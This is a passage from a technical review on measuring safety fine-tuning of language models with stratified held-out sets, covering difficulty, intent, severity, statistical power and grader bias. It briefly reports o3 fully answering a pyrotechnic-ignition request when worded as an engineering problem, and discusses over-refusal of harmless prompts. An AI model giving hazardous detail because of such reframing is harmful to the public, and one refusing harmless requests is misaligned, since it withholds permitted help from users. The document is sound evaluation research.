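Human measures of difficulty mostly ordered the problems differently from IRT difficulty. The number of reasoning steps in the solution correlated with IRT difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, but at −0.08 on MATH. The MATH result may understate the agreement, because the team used only problems from the highest official level. School grade and expert ratings also had little relation to IRT difficulty. One question in the hardest bin is for third-graders and is about what happens to a rolling ball when it is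 pushed in the direction it is already moving. Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Mixtral 8x7B all got it wrong, but all three correctly classified an enzyme in a college-level question from the easiest bin. A team that sorts prompts by how hard they look to people may therefore put many prompts that are easy for the model in its "hard" stratum.

Kordi and colleagues then fine-tuned models on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Scores improved most in neighbouring bins and less in distant ones, where they sometimes fell below those of the original model. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins made a 14-billion-parameter model worse at the easy ones. The study measured capabilities rather than alignment, and only before and after fine-tuning. Its results are still a good reason to cover the whole range of difficulty, because a score at one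 level is a poor guide to scores at the others.

In safety testing, a difficult prompt is one that draws unsafe answers even from fairly safe models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted IRT models to eight benchmarks and 192 language models. They added a discrimination parameter a, which measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones:

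P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, so the Rasch model, which assumes constant discrimination, fitted badly. Kordi and colleagues had chosen the Rasch model because richer versions gave unstable estimates, and one version put questions that no model could answer in the middle of the difficulty scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reduced the instability with prior distributions that pull extreme estimates back.

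Their results show that a single difficulty scale won't work for safety. Models that did well on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, also did well on SORRY-Bench, a similar benchmark, with a correlation of 0.89. But scores on both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with scores on a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful. As a model becomes stricter, the harmful prompts get easier for it and the harmless ones get harder, so a team needs to measure difficulty separately for the two kinds.

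A change in one harm category can also go unnoticed in an overall ability score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible, either on every prompt or only in the harm category where the model was weakest. The general instruction raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units, while the targeted one raised it by no more than about 0.35. A separate test for unlikely patterns, such as failing easy prompts while passing hard ones, flagged 90% of the targeted runs but also 10% of normal models.

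Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) warn in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* that IRT parameters such as difficulty describe prompts relative to the models used in the fit and are not intrinsic to the prompts. Those models are usually finished products, so a prompt that nearly all of them handle well may still be hard for a model that has just started alignment training.

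Both teams use IRT to shorten benchmarks, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest using the short versions to monitor checkpoints. The selection favours prompts with a high value of a²P(1−P), which are those that discriminate well and that the model passes about half the time. It drops prompts that every model passes. This is efficient for ranking models but risky for monitoring fine-tuning, because a model that starts to answer blunt requests for weapon instructions will fail exactly the prompts that every other model passes. One method that Spagliardi and colleagues tested draws evenly from four levels of difficulty, with little loss of accuracy. On AIR-Bench, the ranking from 38 prompts chosen this way had a correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking, compared with 0.95 for 38 prompts chosen freely. But even this method starts by discarding prompts on which nearly all models behave alike.

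### Topics that people label and topics that they miss

Most safety benchmarks come with fixed topic labels. AIR-Bench, for example, has 314 risk categories. Such labels are easy to understand and stay the same across checkpoints, but they cover only the distinctions their designers thought of.

Medical imaging researchers studied this problem before it became a concern for language models. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, gave the name hidden stratification to unrecognised groups within a labelled class that can affect a model's performance. They compared three ways of finding these groups, one of which is to write a fuller list of labels in advance. After a radiologist labelled hip fractures by type, they found that a model that detected 98.1% of all fractures detected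 only 90.0% of the subtle ones. This method takes a lot of expert time and misses any group that isn't on the list.

They also had a radiologist review the errors of a model that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the usual treatment, so the model had apparently learned to recognise patients whom doctors had already treated. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, who were in much greater danger. The overall AUC was 0.87 because 80% of the cases had drains. Error audits can find groups that nobody predicted, but the auditor must recognise the pattern, which is hard when a group is rare.

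The team's third method was automatic clustering, which groups examples by the model's internal representation of them. On the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 17% of cases in a high-error cluster and 84% of cases in a low-error cluster. On bone and joint X-rays, the clusters did not separate the known groups.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) introduced GEORGE, a method that clusters the examples within each class and uses the clusters in place of subclass labels. When classifying pictures as land birds or water birds, an ordinary model had an accuracy of 97.3% overall, 63.3% on its worst true subclass and 76.8% on its worst cluster. The clusters therefore revealed most of the problem but understated it, probably because they mixed the difficult birds with others. One cluster caught at least 91% of the water birds photographed on land, but these could make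 up as little as 19% of the cluster. Standard clustering methods also tended to miss small groups, and setting the number of clusters too high produced spurious ones.

Sohoni and colleagues also tested whether separate scores help in choosing a checkpoint. Choosing the ordinary model's checkpoint by validation accuracy on the worst true subclass, instead of average accuracy, raised its test accuracy on the worst subclass from 63.3% to 68.8% without changing the training. This is direct evidence for choosing checkpoints with stratified curves, although it comes from image classification and the method requires the true subclass labels.

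More recent work clusters examples without even using class labels. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues combined image features from a separate model with the predictions of the model under test. For both chest X-rays and skin lesions, their groups had larger gaps in accuracy than groups based on recorded details such as age and sex. The worst skin-lesion group had an accuracy of 5% and contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so the model must have called nearly all of them malignant. The method weighted the model's predictions heavily, so it may have just grouped false alarms together. Before such a group can serve as a stratum, it needs a description that someone can apply without seeing the model's predictions. Many of the chest X-ray groups matched no recorded attribute, so it is hard to tell what their members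 have in common.

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models. *BehaviorBox* (2025) searches for groups of text on which two models perform differently, because the relevant categories are often hard to know beforehand. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) reduced the human work by asking an annotator about only the most uncertain cases. For several groups of errors in detecting toxic comments, this gave competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the labels. *FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks largely by which models fail them, so a cluster can include tasks from different benchmarks. These clusters help find weaknesses, but someone still has to work out what each weakness is.

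### Risk: the user's intent and the severity of the answer

Topic is a rough guide to risk, since a question about explosives may come from a chemistry student or a bomber. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) divided prompts by the user's apparent intent. A benign prompt is clearly harmless, a malicious one states or strongly implies a wish to do harm, and a dual-use one could serve either purpose. They had a reasoning model assign these labels from the prompt alone. It tended to be cautious and labelled some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

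They used the labels to test a new method called safe-completion training. Older methods taught models when to refuse, while this one multiplies an answer's safety score by its helpfulness score, so an unsafe answer scores low or zero however helpful it is. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users to compare two models that differed only in their safety training. The new method made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. In a less controlled comparison of released models, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

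An overall safety score on the same prompts can mostly reflect one topic, because 67% of them were about illicit behaviour. Another 14% were about hate, and erotic content and sensitive information made up about 10% each. Most of the dual-use prompts were also about illicit behaviour, so a separate curve for them would largely track that topic too.

Yuan and colleagues also graded the harm in each answer as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers had moderate or high severity, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. Failures can become more frequent but less severe. In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training slightly increased failures on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, but the extra failures were probably less severe.

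A prompt's intent label can stay fixed throughout training, but the severity of the answer changes with the checkpoint. Severity is therefore a score to plot, rather than a way to divide the prompts. To define a high-risk stratum, a team needs to know how much harm a fully compliant answer to each prompt could do. The biological set comes close to such a stratum, since Yuan and colleagues built most of it from prompts to which a detailed answer could be dangerous.

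Severity curves should also include safe answers in the denominator. Suppose a model's unsafe rate falls from 10% to 4%, while the share of unsafe answers that are severe rises from 30% to 50%. Severe answers have fallen from 3% to 2% of all answers, but a plot of unsafe answers alone would make the model look more dangerous.

Risk and difficulty are different properties, as an example from Yuan and colleagues shows. They asked o3 for the same information about igniting pyrotechnic material in two ways. It answered fully when the request read like an engineering problem and refused when the wording was more suggestive of harm. The potential damage was the same, but the engineering version was much harder for the model to handle safely. A harmless question can also be hard if the model is inclined to refuse it. IRT difficulty can't capture the distinction between risk and difficulty when the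 scoring reduces every answer to safe or unsafe, a limitation Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge in their own work.

Risk and difficulty can still occur together. In the chest X-rays, the untreated patients were both at the greatest risk and the hardest to diagnose. If a model scores low on a high-risk stratum, a team should compare that score with its score on lower-risk prompts of similar difficulty before concluding that the model has a particular problem with dangerous topics.

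### Fixed strata or new ones at each checkpoint

A prompt's topic, intent and potential severity don't change during fine-tuning, but its difficulty for the model does. Suppose the hard stratum starts as 200 held-out prompts with solve rates below 20%, and by the end 120 of them have solve rates above 80% while the other 80 are still below 20%. If the stratum keeps its original members, its curve shows the improvement. If the team reselects the prompts below 20% at each checkpoint, the stratum's score stays below 20% by definition, and the improvement appears only as a drop in its size from 200 prompts to 80.

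Fixed strata are therefore better for the main curves. Gao and colleagues found a stable learning order, which suggests that one ranking can last for a whole run, although a larger model may need a new one. Fixed clusters are also better, because if a team reclusters the prompts at each checkpoint, a cluster's score may change because its members changed. Sohoni and colleagues avoided this by fitting the clusters once and using them to compare all the checkpoints of the next training run.

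Recomputed groups are still useful as a supplement. Counting the prompts at each solve rate shows whether improvement is widespread or limited to a few prompts. Listing the prompts that have moved from easy to hard can also point to a new failure, though the team should sample those prompts again because some will have moved by chance.

### A procedure for building the set

These methods fit together into one procedure, although none of the teams above used all of it.

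1. Collect prompts from real use, and add dangerous requests that are too rare to appear there. For each harmful topic, include harmless requests with similar vocabulary. Keep everything out of training, and split it at random into a measurement set and a discovery set.
2. Label each prompt's topic and intent without looking at the model's answers. Have people check a sample, especially near the boundary between dual-use and malicious.
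3. Grade potential severity by considering what a fully compliant answer would contain.
4. Measure difficulty on the starting checkpoint, with harmful and harmless prompts on separate scales. Use repeated samples for prompts, and validation loss from separately trained reference models for preference pairs. Read the hardest examples and correct or remove those with bad labels, but keep the easy prompts that every model passes.
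5. Plot separate curves for topic, intent, potential severity and difficulty. Four topics, three kinds of intent, two levels of severity and three of difficulty would make 72 combinations, many of them nearly empty, so choose a few important ones in advance, such as dual-use prompts with high potential severity.
6. Fix the labels before training starts, and score every checkpoint on the same prompts.
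7. Look for unexpected groups of failures in the discovery set, by reading the errors and by clustering. If a group seems real, write a definition that doesn't depend on the model's answers, find the prompts in the measurement set that fit it, and go back to score the earlier checkpoints on them.

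## Statistical analysis: sample sizes, false alarms and selection artefacts

Splitting a held-out set leaves fewer prompts in each stratum, so each stratum's curve is noisier than the aggregate curve. A stratum of 30 prompts will produce a curve that rises and falls over 50 checkpoints even if the model never changes. Survey statisticians and medical researchers solved most of these problems decades ago, and since 2024 several groups have adapted their methods to language models.

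### The precision of one score

If a model fails on a share p of n unrelated prompts, the standard error of that share is

SE = √( p(1−p) / n ),

and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. At a failure rate of 10%, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points with 1,000 prompts and 5.5 points with 30.

The standard error formula is unreliable when failures are rare. If a model gives no harmful answers on 30 prompts, the estimated standard error is zero, as if the true rate were known to be zero. But a model with a true rate of 9.5% would give no harmful answers on 30 prompts 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ = 0.05), so at 95% confidence the rate could still be nearly 10%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 prompts without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

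Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small evaluations with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval based on the Beta distribution, both of which keep a sensible width when there are no failures. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the Wilson interval for pass rates on 15 to 100 items. He advises against bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, because they were too narrow in nearly every simulation.

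Repeated answers to one prompt add less information than new prompts. Suppose a model always fails on three of 30 prompts and never on the rest, and a team samples ten answers to each. Treating the 300 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.7 points, but the team has learned about only 30 prompts, and the correct figure is about 5.5. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the answers to each prompt and calculating the standard error from those averages. With K answers per prompt,

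SE² = ( V + σ²/K ) / n,

where V is the variance of the true failure rate from prompt to prompt and σ² is the average variance of single answers around that rate. More answers shrink only the second term. If a team cares only about these particular prompts, V drops out and extra answers are enough, but then the result says nothing about similar prompts outside the set.

### The change between two checkpoints

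A team that scores two checkpoints on the same prompts should compare them prompt by prompt. If d is the change in one prompt's average score, the standard error of the mean change is √(Var(d)/n). With one answer per prompt, it becomes

SE = √( ( u + v − (u − v)² ) / n ),

where u is the share of prompts that went from wrong to right and v the share that went from right to wrong.

In the invented example at the start, the score on 200 hard prompts fell from 20% to 14%. If the two scores came from separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 3.7 points, and a fall of six points could easily be chance. Suppose instead that both scores came from the same prompts, and that the model failed 14 it had passed before and passed two it had failed. The paired standard error is then 2.0 points, and the fall is clearly real. If those counts were 30 and 18, the standard error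 would be 3.4 points and the evidence would be weak again. Both cases produce the same two scores, so a team can distinguish them only if it keeps the result for every prompt.

The smallest change that a two-sided test at the 5% level will detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 standard errors. In Miller's example with 198 questions, this minimum is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Detecting a three-point change required 969 questions, even with no noise from sampling answers.

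Safety tests are often small. Kaplan (2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*) fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it harmful, and measured how their behaviour changed on other topics. With a set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable change ranged from 11 to 23 points. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, reducing the smallest detectable change from 15 points to five would take about 315 requests. A flat curve from a small stratum is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed, and the plot should show how large a change the stratum could have missed.

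Kaplan also ran a null test by having each model answer every question twice and comparing the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. On questions about self-interest, the 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero in two of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. Any team can run this test on one checkpoint before trusting its error bars.

### Prompts that come from the same source

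Prompts can also be related to each other. Test writers often make several prompts from one template or wrap different requests in the same jailbreak, and a model that handles one of them well will tend to handle the others well. If each source supplies m prompts and the scores within a source have correlation ρ, the variance of the average grows by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on school mathematics problems. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so by the formula 100 problems from ten templates carry about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. Programming tasks from the same code repository were much less alike, with a correlation of about 0.04. The paper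 gives no comparable figure for harmful requests, so a team should estimate ρ from its own earlier results.

The standard correction for related prompts adds up the deviations within each source before squaring them, and it works badly with few sources. When Qiu resampled whole templates to get 95% intervals, they contained the true score only 85% of the time with ten templates. With tasks from only two repositories, coverage fell to 53%. Widening ordinary intervals by a design effect estimated on other data brought coverage to between 93% and 98%. A harm category built from three or four templates needs this kind of outside estimate, or more templates.

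### Dividing a fixed testing budget

Neyman allocation, the classical rule for dividing a sampling budget, samples each stratum in proportion to its size times the standard deviation within it (*TS-Neyman*, 2026). This gives the most precise overall average, which is the wrong goal if the purpose is to see each stratum separately.

Suppose a team can test 1,000 prompts per checkpoint. The model fails on 5% of everyday prompts (90% of use), 20% of dual-use prompts (9% of use) and 2% of high-severity prompts (1% of use). The last column of the table gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the high-severity failure rate if the model passes every high-severity prompt in the test.

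| Allocation | Everyday | Dual-use | High-severity | SE of the usage-weighted average | High-severity rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to use | 900 | 90 | 10 | 0.76 points | 26% |
| Neyman | 840 | 154 | 6 | 0.74 points | 39% |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 334 | 1.09 points | 0.9% |

Equal allocation makes the average somewhat less precise but the high-severity curve far more useful. A sensible plan is to decide which failure rate the test must be able to rule out in each important stratum, assign enough prompts to do that, and divide the remaining prompts by Neyman's rule.

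Neyman's rule also needs the standard deviations in advance, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that these depend on labels that aren't available before the test. A pilot can supply estimates, but *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that noise from a small pilot can make the result worse than it would be with a balanced allocation. The danger is greatest for rare failures. If the pilot finds none in a stratum, its estimated standard deviation is zero, and the rule assigns it no prompts. The allocation algorithm in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) avoids this by setting a minimum number of labels for each stratum.

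Even for the average, stratified sampling gives only a modest gain. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), equal and proportional allocation each reduced squared error by about 9% compared with simple random sampling, and an approximate Neyman allocation reduced it by about 16%.

### A thousand tests and fifty false alarms

If a team tracks 20 strata across 50 checkpoints and tests each score for a change from the starting model, it runs 1,000 tests. Even if nothing has changed, a 5% significance threshold will produce about 50 false alarms.

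False alarms will tend to come in runs. Every test in a stratum uses the same starting score, so if the starting model happened to do unusually well, all the later checkpoints will look worse. Waiting for a second alarm at the next checkpoint is therefore poor protection. Sampling extra answers from the starting model helps more, as does repeating a suspicious comparison with fresh answers from both checkpoints.

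The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.005%, and a change must reach 4.1 standard errors instead of 1.96. To keep the same chance of detecting a given change, each stratum would need about three times as many prompts. Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms with slightly more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/1,000, the next with 0.05/999 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

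The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and keeps the expected share of false alarms among all alarms below 5%. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05·k/1,000, and flags the tests with the k smallest p-values. The software package described in *evalci* (2026) applies either Holm's method or Benjamini–Hochberg to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report. Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf method for samples of at least 30 because it accounts for the correlation between tests and so loses less power.

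Strict corrections suit a published claim that fine-tuning damaged performance on a particular stratum. During training, a false alarm may only require a retest, while a missed failure could reach users. The team could keep the 5% threshold as a screen and retest every alarm on fresh answers from both checkpoints. If the retests are independent, about two or three of the 50 false alarms will recur. Running fewer tests also helps. With three strata chosen in advance and ten checkpoints, there are 30 tests, and the Bonferroni threshold is 3.1 standard errors.

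### Alarms that allow repeated looks

Holm's method and Benjamini–Hochberg require all the p-values at once, so a team can't use them to decide whether to stop a run early. Bonferroni's method works during training only if the team knows in advance how many times it will check the curves. Sequential tests remove that restriction by treating the test as a bet against the hypothesis that nothing has gone wrong.

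Suppose a team wants an alarm when the harmful rate in a stratum exceeds 1%. It keeps a score that starts at 1, and multiplies it by 5 after each harmful answer and by 0.96 after each safe one. Each factor is the answer's probability at a harmful rate of 5% divided by its probability at 1%. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 20. If the true rate never exceeds 1%, the score does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks and whenever it stops. With 20 strata, a threshold of 400 keeps the chance of any false alarm during the run to at most 5%. If the true rate is 5%, the score takes roughly 75 answers to reach 20 and 145 to reach 400.

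*Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) develops tests with this guarantee for data that come in related groups. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses a similar bet to test whether a model's behaviour has changed by more than a set tolerance. Other work uses confidence sequences, intervals that hold at every sample size at once. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these let an evaluator stop querying a model once the score is precise enough.

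The guarantee for such a bet on a stratified curve requires that the chance of a harmful answer stay at or below 1%, given everything seen so far. If a team puts the same 100 prompts to every checkpoint in the same order, one prompt that always fails will multiply the stake by 5 each time it appears, even though the overall rate is only 1%. Drawing prompts at random for each answer restores the guarantee but loses some of the precision of paired comparisons. If the draws come from a fixed set, the guarantee covers only the average rate on that set.

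A failure that begins late is also hard to detect. After 500 safe answers, the stake in the example has shrunk to about a billionth, and raising it back to 20 would take 15 harmful answers. The team can instead start a new bet at every checkpoint and track the average of all the bets, counting those not yet started as 1. The guarantee still holds for this average. With 50 checkpoints, one late bet must reach nearly 1,000 to raise the alarm on its own, which takes about 170 answers at a harmful rate of 5%.

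### Regression to the mean

Suppose the starting model solves a prompt half the time, and a team runs the prompt eight times to measure its difficulty. The model will succeed at most twice in 37 of the 256 equally likely sequences of success and failure, or 14% of the time. If the team puts every prompt with at most two successes in its "hard" stratum, that stratum may include many prompts the model solves half the time. These prompts average 22% on the first eight attempts but 50% on fresh ones, so they show a 28-point gain even though the model has learned nothing. Prompts that land in the "easy" stratum by luck show a false decline.

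This could produce the pattern that stratified curves are meant to detect, in which hard and easy prompts move in different directions. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared released versions of two model families on 2,000 knowledge questions, with ten answers to each. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, 163 of the questions with low starting scores reliably improved and none got worse, while 105 with high starting scores got worse and none improved. The groups were based on the same answers as the starting scores, so some of this is regression to the mean, as Cacioli acknowledges. The analysis also dropped questions that both versions always got wrong, so a question with a starting score of zero stayed in only if its score rose.

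Some of the change was probably real. Llama got worse at physics and better at law, while a pair of Qwen models did the reverse. Regression to the mean would not affect one subject differently from another. But the number of questions on which Qwen got worse was no higher than shuffling the version labels could produce.

The remedy is to assign strata with one sample of answers and measure the starting score with another. In the example, the misplaced prompts then start at about 50% and stay there. Only more attempts will keep them out of the hard stratum, where they don't belong. With 32 attempts and a cutoff of eight successes, a prompt with a true rate of 50% is placed in that stratum 0.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues' use of validation losses from separate reference models also avoids the selection artefact, because chance variation in the tracked model's answers doesn't affect the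 sorting.

Choosing the stratum with the most striking result has the same effect. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven dimensions of behaviour. The overall score did not change, but the scores on two dimensions did, so Kaplan wrote new questions for those two. On the new questions, the decline in one of them shrank from about 18 points to 12. The early estimate was too imprecise to prove that selection caused the difference, but checking for it at all required new questions.

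### Graders that err more in some strata

The formulas so far assume that each answer has the correct label. In practice a language model usually does the grading, and its error rates can differ enough between strata that the grader ranks the strata in the wrong order. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had people label 1,250 responses from two OpenAI models and compared their labels with those of a GPT-5 grader. People found 33 responses with harmful violent content, but the grader flagged 139. For sexual content, people found 58 and the grader flagged 47. A plot of the grader's labels would therefore show violence as by far the bigger problem, although people found more harmful responses in the sexual category.

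An overall rate can hide differences between kinds of harm. The three safety graders in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of responses on average, but each was more sensitive to certain kinds of harm. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that graders were generally more consistent on violence and crime than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. One grader gave matching safety verdicts on translations of the same advice 98.7% of the time, but it called nearly everything safe, and its agreement corrected for chance was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect.

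If TPR is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags and FPR is the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake, then

flagged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · true rate.

Kaplan's argument that a grader's biases cancel when it scores a model before and after a change is only partly right. A constant false-positive rate (FPR) cancels, but the measured change is still the true change multiplied by TPR − FPR, where TPR is the true-positive rate. In the violence category, Hu and colleagues' grader flagged 21 of the 33 harmful responses and 118 of the 1,217 safe ones. If the true rate of harmful responses doubled from 2.6% to 5.3%, the flagged rate would rise only from 11.1% to 12.5%. Fine-tuning could also change the grader's error rates. Nearly half of its errors involved educational or explanatory framing, so a model that learned to explain its refusals at greater length might appear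 to become more harmful.

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a corrected estimate, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. A team would have to estimate those rates separately for each stratum, which takes many human labels. With 200 safe violence-related responses labelled by people, the standard error of the FPR in the example is 2.1 points. This alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 3.8 points, more than the true rate of 2.6%, and grading more answers by machine would not reduce this part of the error. For rare, severe harms it may be better to have people read every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest.

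*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the equation to a release test. Showing that a true failure rate is below a limit requires a flagged rate below the limit's equivalent on the grader's scale, minus a margin for sampling error and for uncertainty about the grader. Another approach, prediction-powered inference, uses a random sample of human labels to estimate and remove the grader's bias. Arawjo found that it kept false positives near their intended rate, while tests on raw grader scores did not, even when the grader agreed closely with people. Dividing the human labels among strata according to how well the grader does in each saved up to 12.9% of the work in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026).

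The choice of grader and the wording of its instructions are also sources of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors calculated without them were 53% to 70% too small in applications to safety and political ideology. A team should at least keep the grader and its instructions fixed for the whole run, and regrade old answers if either changes.

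### Using the same held-out set again and again

A held-out set gives an unbiased score only as long as nobody uses it to make choices. Suppose 50 checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 10% in a stratum of 100 prompts, and the noise in their scores is independent. The best of the 50 will show a rate of about 4% on average. A team that releases this checkpoint and reports its score will therefore understate the failure rate by about 6 percentage points, purely by chance. Stratified curves make the problem worse, because small strata are noisier and there are more of them to choose by.

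Scoring the chosen checkpoint again with fresh answers removes the luck that came from sampling, but not the luck in the choice of prompts, since the checkpoint may suit these 100 prompts better than others like them. If the team tunes several runs to the same curves, the whole recipe may come to suit these prompts too. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly this happens in safety fine-tuning.

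Only new prompts can reveal a selection artefact. Lambert and colleagues used unseen benchmarks for this purpose with Tülu 3, though not for safety. For stratified curves, a team could set aside a third part of the held-out set, separate from the measurement and discovery sets, with enough prompts in each high-risk stratum to rule out a failure rate high enough to matter. The team would score only the chosen checkpoint on this part, report the result whatever it was, and replace the prompts if the result led to further training.

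## Training experiments: easy and hard items followed through preference training and reinforcement learning

In published training runs, models usually improve less on hard items than on easy ones, and sometimes they improve on the hard items much later. Some of these results come from held-out items and others from training data. In a few studies, the way researchers sorted the items could have produced part of the pattern. The reinforcement-learning results cover mathematics, code, formal puzzles and, in one small experiment, images of handwritten digits, and none of them measures refusals, honesty or harm.

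### Preference training: wrong rankings that stay wrong

In 2024, Chen and colleagues carried out the first detailed study of how often chat models give the preferred answer in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. On validation data from several common preference datasets, most models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. The team also calculated the accuracy that perfect training would reach, given the starting model's probabilities and the share of people who preferred each answer. On one validation set, models fell short of this ideal by 19 to 59 percentage points. Zephyr 7B, trained with DPO, ranked 42% of pairs correctly, compared with an ideal of about 99%.

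Answer length explains some of this gap. Every extra token lowers an answer's total probability, and people tend to prefer longer answers, so the preferred answer can rank lower just because it is longer. After an adjustment for length, Zephyr ranked 54% of pairs correctly, which is still close to chance and far below the adjusted ideal of 98%.

The team ran DPO on three models, with three random seeds each, using Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They sorted 1,000 training pairs by whether the starting model had ranked them correctly. The loss fell steadily, but DPO mostly widened the margin on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Few of the wrong rankings had reversed when validation loss was lowest, even though the models had trained on these pairs. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the models were overfitting. Regression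 to the mean can't explain the result, because the team computed the probabilities exactly instead of estimating them from sampled answers.

Ranking accuracy is also an unreliable guide to the quality of a model's written answers. Chen and colleagues compared checkpoints of one model on ranking accuracy and on win rate, the share of its answers that a GPT-4 grader preferred to another model's. Both rose early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Ranking accuracy on a stratum of hard preference pairs could therefore improve while the model's answers to the same prompts get worse.

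Later work followed preference pairs of different difficulty. Gao and colleagues found that models learn held-out pairs in a fairly stable order, so late learning is not limited to training data. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right*, models learned pairs with small rating gaps most slowly. The ratings existed before training, so regression to the mean in the trained models' scores can't explain this result. But pairs with small gaps are also more likely to be mislabeled, which may be why the models learned them slowly. The curves also come from training data, with a separate model for each level of difficulty, so they don't show how easy and hard pairs compete within one run.

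### Training on hard pairs by imitation

The small-margin study also proposes MixDPO, a different way to train on hard pairs. The model is first trained with DPO on the pairs with larger rating gaps, from easiest to hardest, and then with SFT on the preferred answers from the hardest pairs. In UltraFeedback, the hardest pairs are the 7,387 with a rating gap below 0.5. MixDPO switches to SFT for these pairs because DPO on two similar answers can lower the probability of both, whereas SFT directly raises the probability of the preferred one.

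With Llama 3 8B, MixDPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO and 8.9% for Selective DPO, which drops hard pairs. But on Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user requests, its win rate was 16.6%, compared with 20.4% for ordinary DPO. With Mistral 7B, MixDPO improved the AlpacaEval 2 score from 5.1% to 7.7% and made almost no difference on Arena-Hard. The method also depends on using SFT for only a few pairs. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 1.5 put about half the dataset into the SFT stage and lowered Llama's length-adjusted win rate to 3.8%.

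All these scores come from general conversation benchmarks at the end of training, so they don't show whether the model learned to rank the hard pairs. It may not have, because SFT leaves out the rejected answers, and Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on preferred answers alone did little to improve ranking accuracy. MixDPO could therefore improve the model's writing while leaving most of the wrong rankings in place. Testing this would require a held-out set of small-gap pairs, with one curve for ranking accuracy and another for the quality of the model's own answers.

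### Reinforcement learning: hard problems that stall or lag

The clearest example of hard items barely improving comes from competitive programming. In *DRIVE*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 175 problems. They grouped the problems by the model's accuracy over eight attempts when each problem first came up, and plotted each group's accuracy during training. Accuracy rose fastest on problems with medium initial accuracy and barely rose on those with low initial accuracy. Problems with high initial accuracy had little room for improvement.

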